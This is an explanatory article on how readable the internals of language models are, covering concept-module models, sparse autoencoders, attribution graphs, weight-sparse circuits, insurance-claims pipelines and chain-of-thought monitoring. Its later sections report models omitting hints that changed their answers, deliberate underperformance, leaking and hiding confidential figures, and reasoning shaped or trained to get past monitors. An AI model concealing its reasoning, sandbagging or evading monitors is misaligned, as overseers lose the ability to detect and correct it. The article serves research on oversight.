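The main weakness of this figure is that it counts unlabelled concepts as interpretable. If the labelled concepts contributed nothing and the unlabelled ones reproduced the activity perfectly, the interpretable share would be 100%. Guide Labs answers that people can often work out what an unlabelled concept means. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of new concepts, including one for British spelling and one for the word "you" in six languages. That makes some of the unlabelled part readable, but there are three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones, and someone has to interpret each of them after training.

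A high share also doesn't mean that the concepts determine which token scores highest. Adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change their ranking, so only the differences between scores matter. In this invented example, a model is completing the sentence "This patient's condition is".

| Token | Labelled | Unlabelled | Remainder | Total score | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
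| "urgent" | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 84% |
| "routine" | 2.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 94% |

The concepts alone would give 8.0 for "urgent" and 8.5 for "routine", but the model ranks "urgent" higher. The remainder therefore determines the answer, even though the average concept share is 89%. Most of that share comes from the unlabelled concepts, which contribute equally to both tokens and so don't affect the choice. The GLM's share of the average insurance price had the same weakness.

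Ignoring the signs can also inflate the share. If the labelled concepts add 4 to a score, the unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1, the concept share is 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. But the two sets of concepts cancel out, so the total score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution.

Engineering choices can change the concept share without making the model easier to understand. When Madsen and colleagues compressed the table of unlabelled concepts in a smaller test model to save memory, the concept share fell from about 90% to 80%, while performance stayed the same. During instruction training the share rose, but the labelled and unlabelled concepts overlapped more, which made it harder to tell which of them carried a piece of information.

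Madsen and colleagues conclude that the share interpretable parts account for grows as models get larger. Their data don't show whether the remainder would eventually disappear. A curve fitted to computing power alone levels off at 100%, while one fitted to model size and amount of training text levels off at about 86%.

### What happens without the remainder

Removing the remainder is a more direct test, and Guide Labs has tried it in two ways. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that dropping the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues also trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a remainder, and it was clearly worse at predicting text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the same design with a remainder.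 Guessing would score 25%, so training without the remainder removed almost half of the advantage over chance.

These results are compatible. Steerling-8B's training randomly switched off part of the remainder, 10% at first and later 30%, so the model was trained to work without some of it. The smaller model was trained without a remainder. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss changes in the model's probabilities that are too small to change its answer.

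In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (December 2025), Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo described a module without a remainder and said that every prediction must go through concepts. The released model has a remainder, and Madsen and colleagues say they kept it because removing it reduced performance too much.

Neither experiment removed the unlabelled concepts. Doing so would show how well the model works using only the concepts an inspector has names for.

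### Do the names fit the concepts?

Each active concept in this design adds a known amount to the score. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, therefore overstates the problem when it objects that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. But the name attached to each amount could still be wrong or incomplete.

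Madsen and colleagues draw the same distinction. In their example, a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's calculated effect on the output would be correct, but its name would be misleading. They don't claim that the entire model is understandable. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's parameters, and it remains opaque how the other layers produce the activity that the module splits.

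Another language model checked the names by rating how well the tokens each concept promotes match its description, and gave an average of 3.77 out of 5. In an experiment with the smaller model, the rating reached about 3.7 when training kept supplying the correct concepts half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when training gradually stopped supplying them. The model's language performance was the same either way, so measuring performance doesn't reveal when the names stop fitting. The same was true of the image classifiers that worked well with meaningless concept names.

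If the concepts control the output as their names suggest, changing them should correct mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. In the cases written by physicians, Steerling-8B recognised 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between recognised and missed hazards.

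| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The chosen concepts worked no better than random ones, and both changes did more harm than good. Switching the chosen concepts off also worked better than any other fixed setting Basu and colleagues tried, which is odd if those concepts help the model recognise danger.

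The test is harsh, though. The released model had no training in following instructions, and its original answers were randomly sampled, so some might have changed without any intervention. Basu and colleagues also describe the library as medical, although it covers many subjects. The result is good evidence that this way of editing concepts doesn't reliably fix triage errors, but weaker evidence about whether any particular concept has the wrong name.

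### Rewriting a finished model's activity

Most language models have no concept module, so researchers try to make their activity readable after training. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a sum of features:

activity = strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + reconstruction error

Each direction is a fixed pattern of activity, and its strength measures how much of that pattern is present. An autoencoder may have millions of features, but training penalises it for using many at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers then look for texts on which a feature is strong and name it after what those texts have in common. A heavier penalty tends to make features easier to name and the reconstruction less accurate.

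The usual measure of accuracy is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activity that the features reproduce. It can be high even when the features miss information the model uses. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers. One depends on the topic and has a standard deviation of 10, and the other depends on whether a statement is true and has a standard deviation of 1. Features that reproduce the first number and ignore the second explain 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%, of the variance. But if later layers use only the second number to answer true-or-false questions, the answers would be no better than chance when this reconstruction replaces the activity.

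Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activity. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

### Structure in the error

More features reduce the error, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues' results fitted a curve that levels off above zero as the autoencoder grows. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remaining error in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A linear formula could predict about half of this error from the model's original activity. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, was harder for new autoencoders to learn, so it probably contains fewer simple features. It also made the model's predictions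 worse in proportion to its size, which suggests that it reflects a loss of useful information rather than harmless noise.

Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. The error is concentrated in particular contexts, so an inspector can't treat it as small random noise spread over all text.

Training on a narrower range of text changes what the features miss. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same Gemma model. The clinical autoencoders left a smaller error, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. The general-purpose ones missed simple patterns in the clinical text that they could have represented. A measurement on general text may therefore overstate how much of the model the features account for in a hospital.

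A small error wouldn't prove that the features are the ones the model uses. Madsen and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders with random features matched fully trained ones on some standard tests. Autoencoders trained from different random starts also learned different features. Madsen and colleagues are promoting a rival approach, but these findings bear on whether a list of features identifies what the model uses or is one of many possible descriptions.

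### Error nodes in attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes activity at one point but doesn't show how the model computes it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored transcoders, which imitate a step of the computation. A transcoder takes the input to one of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token's activity separately, and predicts the block's output using readable features. It doesn't imitate attention, the other main part of each layer, which moves information between tokens.

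In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended this with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of the current MLP block and all later ones. They built a replacement model by replacing every MLP block's output with the transcoder's and leaving attention unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

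The 50% figure comes from a deliberately difficult set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because the others were too easy to be interesting. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But the replacement model still uses the original model's attention, so even a perfect match wouldn't make the whole computation readable.

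Small errors can add up to a result like this because each layer works on the output of earlier layers. If each of 17 layers independently preserved the right answer 96% of the time, all 17 would preserve it only about half the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). Real errors aren't independent, but Ameisen and colleagues also note that they can compound.

To explain the original model's answer to a particular prompt, researchers calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output at every layer and token, and add it back as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns at the values the original model used. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

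An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model, with arrows showing how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The fixed extra terms appear as error nodes. These have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph shows what an error affected but not what caused it. Error nodes play the same role as the opaque correction in an insurance hybrid.

The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain the answer. A local model with useless features would also match, because the error nodes would supply everything. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important nodes to make a graph small enough to study. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour, but it can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

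Freezing attention also prevents the graphs from showing what affects where the model directs its attention. Ameisen and colleagues graphed how the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the letter N. The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to "DAG", but almost no influence from "National". They suspect that this word mainly affects where the model directs its attention.

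### A good match can hide the real steps

Even without any error, a transcoder may compute the right output differently from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small logical network whose true workings are known. The transcoder replaced the network's chain of several steps with a sum of direct, one-step effects.

For example, suppose a model works out that Lyon is in France, and then that France uses the euro. A feature for "Lyon" that can write to every later layer could supply both "France" and "euro" directly. This needs fewer active features than the real chain, so the penalty meant to make the explanation readable can favour the wrong explanation. An inspector would see an arrow from "Lyon" to "euro" and might conclude that changing the country inside the model would not change the currency it gives.

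The same work gives preliminary evidence that the problem also occurs in real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different explanations of the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that their replacement model might use different mechanisms from the original. They therefore test each explanation by strengthening or weakening a feature in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. The effects generally matched in direction and pattern, with some deviations. A match makes that explanation more credible, but the test has to be done separately for each behaviour an inspector cares about.

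### Models with very few connections

Researchers can avoid a separate description by training a model whose own connections are easy to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron had only a few connections.

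The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could still do the task well with everything outside it frozen at its average activity. The performance they required corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

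One circuit determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later attention step finds that mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it performs the task almost perfectly when the rest of the model is frozen. Removing the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damages performance, so the model relies on them.

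Here the readable part accounts for nearly all of a behaviour, but the behaviour is narrow. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other text. Some of the components also respond to unrelated things in the wider training data.

The explanations can nevertheless predict failures on new inputs, which is stronger evidence than reproducing known answers. Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and lead the model to choose the wrong number of brackets. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An inspector who had studied the circuit could have found this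 fault before the model failed.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers interpreted three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tests whether single weights have a meaning that holds across tasks. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, far more than in ordinary models. The study also counts weights of zero as trivially interpretable, so a large fraction of all the parameters have an explanation. An inspector should ignore that larger fraction because, if only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable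 before anyone has examined the model.

### Where the comparison with insurance holds

Like an insurance correction, a language model's remainder can be small on average but matter a lot on rare inputs. Suppose that removing it changes one answer in a thousand. The score on a 1,000-question benchmark would barely change. But if all the changed answers are about drug overdoses, and one question in 500 is about overdoses, removing the remainder changes half of the answers on that subject.

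Nobody has measured such a case in these models, but some evidence suggests that the readable parts work less well on unusual material. Sparse autoencoders repeatedly make errors in the same contexts, and general-purpose ones miss patterns in clinical text. When Madsen and colleagues tried to steer Steerling-8B after its main training run, about a third of the concepts they tested, which were among the less common ones, never became active. They later trained the model to respond to steering, which improved the average results.

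An error can also spread further in a language model than in a pricing model, where a correction changes only one premium. A changed token becomes part of the text from which the language model produces the rest of its answer. If the remainder changes the choice from "urgent" to "routine", the next sentences may explain why the patient can wait, and the concepts active in those sentences may account for them well.

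### Where the comparison fails

The comparison fails because the two readable parts are different kinds of thing. A GLM is one of the terms in the price, and its coefficient for under-25s clearly refers to drivers under 25. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder is an approximation fitted to a finished model that runs without it. Someone has to interpret its features to name them, and the names can be wrong even if the reconstruction is accurate.

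Steerling-8B is closer to an insurance hybrid because its concepts contribute directly to the score, though their names are less reliable than a label like "driver's age". Weight-sparse models are even closer in one respect, because researchers read the weights the model uses, but they still have to work out what each neuron detects.

Gao and colleagues partly address the heavy compute needs of sparse models by linking a small sparse model to an ordinary one through "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

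One proposal for the most capable models is to build a bridged sparse model for a single important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, and use it as part of a safety argument. The bridges have their own reconstruction errors, so researchers would need to show that the translation stays accurate on the rare inputs where deception might occur.

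## Does a readable plan or rule around a language model show what decides its output?

A readable rule shows how a system gets from facts to a decision, but if a language model supplies those facts, they may already determine the decision. The model's written reasoning can reveal more, and people who read it catch misbehaviour they would miss if they saw only the model's actions. But the written reasoning sometimes leaves out the factor that changed the answer, and the newest models can do more than earlier ones without writing anything down.

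### Where the opaque part sits

In an insurance hybrid, the opaque correction works alongside the GLM, but in many systems built on language models, the opaque part comes first and supplies facts to a readable rule. An inspector who reads the rule knows what follows from any set of facts, but not whether the facts are right.

The order also affects how much damage an error can do. An insurer can cap a correction at 20% of the GLM's price, but a cap can't limit the effect of a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, which may reduce a full payment to nothing.

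### A claims rule that depends on a language model

Suppose a home insurer publishes a rule for storm claims. The insurer pays if the policy was in force on the day of the damage, the customer reported the damage within 30 days, and a storm caused it. A language model reads each customer's letter and answers yes or no for each condition. Ordinary code then applies the rule to those answers.

In this invented example, 8,000 of 10,000 claims meet all three conditions and 2,000 fail exactly one. The model gets each answer wrong 2% of the time, and its errors are independent.

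| Claims | Number | What causes a wrong decision | Chance | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 8,000 | At least one wrong answer | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% | 470 refused |
| Invalid | 2,000 | Only the answer on the failed condition is wrong | 0.02 × 0.98² = 1.9% | 38 paid |

The system refuses 2,432 claims, and 470 of those refusals (19%) are wrong, even though the model answers 98% of the questions correctly. An auditor who checked the code line by line would find no mistake, because the code applied the rule correctly to all 10,000 sets of answers.

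A longer rule makes this worse. With ten conditions and the same error rate, the system would refuse 18% of valid claims. Each added condition gives the model another chance to decide the case wrongly, even though a more detailed rule may look more transparent.

The average can also hide which claimants the errors affect. If a tenth of the letters are handwritten, and the model gets 11% of answers wrong on those and 1% on typed ones, the overall error rate is still 2%. But the system would refuse about 30% of valid handwritten claims and 3% of valid typed ones.

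The three questions also differ in how much judgement they need. An inspector can check a date against the letter, but it may be debatable whether a storm caused the damage, for example if an old roof leaked during heavy rain. In that case the model makes the decision and the rule only passes it on. The input has a clear name, but the name doesn't show what the model based its answer on, as with the bird classifiers that judged wings by looking at heads.

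The insurer can check the answers without understanding the model. It could have the model quote the sentence behind each answer, and it could show the answers to the customer, who knows when the damage happened. It could also have people reread a random sample of letters. If they find no mistakes in the answers for 150 letters, the model probably misreads fewer than 2% of letters, because at a 2% error rate a sample of that size would have no mistakes only about one time in twenty. Handwritten letters would need their own sample, since a general sample of 150 would include only about 15 of them.

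A related method has the language model translate a question into a program, which a computer then runs. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a version called Faithful CoT, which guarantees that the program's steps are the ones that produce the answer. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation, so if the model reads a €500 excess per claim as €500 per year, the program will run correctly but calculate the wrong payout. Young also notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols.

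### Agents that follow a written workflow

An agent is a language model that can take actions through software tools, such as searching a database or sending a payment. Developers often fix the order of its steps in ordinary code. In a claims workflow, the model might sort a letter by type before the code looks up the policy. The model would then judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and the code would pay the claim, refuse it or pass it to a person. Anyone who reads the code can see which actions are possible and in what order, but not which path a particular letter will take, because that depends on the model's output.

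Code can still give firm guarantees, but only if it applies the limit to a number that the model doesn't supply. If the code blocks every payment above €5,000 until a person approves it, no error by the model can send €8,000 unreviewed. But if the code asks the model to estimate the claim's value and sends only high estimates for review, the model could underestimate an €8,000 repair bill, and the code would pay it without review.

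A log of actions shows which records the agent opened, what the tools returned and what the agent sent. If the software writes the log, it is good evidence of what happened, but weaker evidence of why. For example, a log may show that the agent opened the weather records for the day of the damage, but not that they affected its decision.

How much this matters depends on what the inspector is looking for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a monitor, a second AI model that reviews the first one's work, could flag many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Subtle misbehaviour is harder to recognise. If a model does badly on a piece of safety research, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. OpenAI therefore also gives its monitors the model's written reasoning.

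### Written reasoning as the readable part

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. This text comes from the opaque model itself, unlike a GLM or workflow code.

Researchers call the text faithful if it describes the reasoning that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to work out something about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is incomplete, but anyone who knows that fact can follow it. They focus on monitorability because complete faithfulness is more than oversight needs and may be impossible to measure.

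Unfaithful reasoning can arise in several ways, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend a separate test for each. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification, which researchers can detect by planting a cue in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. The exact wording may also carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the text should lower performance.

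### Do models mention the hints that change their answers?

Researchers at Anthropic ran the best-known test with planted hints in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models rewarded during training for exploiting the hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

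Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer. The table covers the five text hints, which changed 10,276 answers. The last two columns show how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods.

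| Hint | Changed answers | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer earlier | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

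The first judge put the overall rate at 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference between them.

The disagreement between the judges matters as much as the averages. When the hint was a professor's opinion, nearly all the reasoning acknowledged it according to one method, but little more than half did according to the other. The keyword method accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor's view and then present a supposedly independent argument for the same answer, so a mention alone doesn't show why the model chose that answer.

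DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Neither figure can be taken as the model's general rate of faithfulness.

An inspector who read only the final answers would usually miss the hint's influence. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the instruction to select one option may have left little reason to discuss hints in the answer.

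Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be unsound, and something other than the facts probably produced the repeated yes. Reasoning models did better than older ones on this kind of test but still weren't entirely faithful.

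### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into the text

The best argument for relying on written reasoning is based on how transformers work and doesn't assume that models are candid. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, processes each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can't go back to an early one directly, so the model has to write it down as a token and read it again.

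If a task takes 500 sequential steps and a model with 100 layers can do one step per layer, the model must write down at least four intermediate results. So if serious harm requires long planning, a model must write down some of that planning. Models may also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, where they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency a less robust basis for monitoring.

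They caution that the argument shows that the text contains information the model uses, not that people can understand it or that it includes the incriminating part. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning. In the claims example, misreading a date doesn't take a long chain of steps, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the text would reveal the mistake. New designs that let a model take more steps internally would also weaken the argument. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this.

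### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a set of tests in which one model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. The system card describes three types. In the first, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In the second, they use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the third, they ask about a property of the result that they can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

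The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything. Its score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is

g-mean² = share of true cases it flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

In these tests, monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only the actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. This is good evidence that the reasoning contains useful information, though the hint tests show that it is incomplete.

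In the tests with hints, a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. If it picks option B in 20% of runs without a hint and 50% with one, the hint accounts for only 30 of those 50 percentage points, and nobody can tell which individual answers it caused. Guan and colleagues therefore run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. They use some of the runs to select questions where the hint clearly affects the answer and the rest to calculate the score.

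That precaution corrected one of OpenAI's own results, from a test of whether a model was deliberately underperforming. Late in a training run, the model had almost stopped doing so, and the monitor was marked down for failing to detect what was mostly noise. This made monitorability seem to fall.

### The newest measurements

The decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra is harder to dismiss. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When the reasoning was longer, the gap mostly closed, but not in every test.

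One exception involved health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers cited the opinion more often than the earlier model's did, so an inspector can't assume that the reasoning always reveals more than the answer.

Astra was also easier to monitor from its actions alone, but a higher monitorability score didn't always mean better behaviour. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully.

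Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, gives figures from the report. With no written working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a mode without reasoning, so these figures show what Astra can do, not how it usually works. They still weaken the argument from hard tasks, because the model can now do more tasks without written reasoning.

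Another test measures how well models follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also do so for other purposes, so the text is weaker evidence of what decides the output than it was when models had almost no such control. The result doesn't show that Astra misleads anyone in normal use.

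The trend isn't the same everywhere. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind, after accounting for length, found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its reasoning than an earlier Gemini model. They also found that no leading developer publishes everything needed to track these changes, and that the developers' results are hard to compare directly because their tests differ.

### How this differs from an insurance correction

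An insurer that switches off its correction can still price every policy with its GLM. But the claims rule can't be applied without the language model, which supplies its facts, and written reasoning doesn't exist until the model generates it. These systems have no separate readable prediction for the opaque part to adjust. Measures such as the explained variability ratio, which compare the transparent part's predictions with the whole system's, therefore can't be calculated.

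A GLM's coefficient is always part of the price calculation, but a language model learns how its reasoning text connects to its answer, and further training can change that connection. Suppose an insurer trains a model with a penalty whenever its reasoning mentions a claimant's neighbourhood. The model can avoid the penalty either by ignoring the neighbourhood or by still using it without mentioning it.

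The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore advises developers, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the reasoning text. That may not be enough because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, training a model's final answers to look good can also affect its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during training, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure.

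In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better or have certain changes to their design. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Developers use these methods to make models more capable, so Pachocki and colleagues expect reasoning to become harder to monitor.

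Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through other training, including one trained to write more briefly and one trained to get past a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. Reasoning can predict an output well without giving the true reasons for it, but they also found gains in faithfulness. They leave open how well the improvement would survive further training, especially as models learn to do more without writing.
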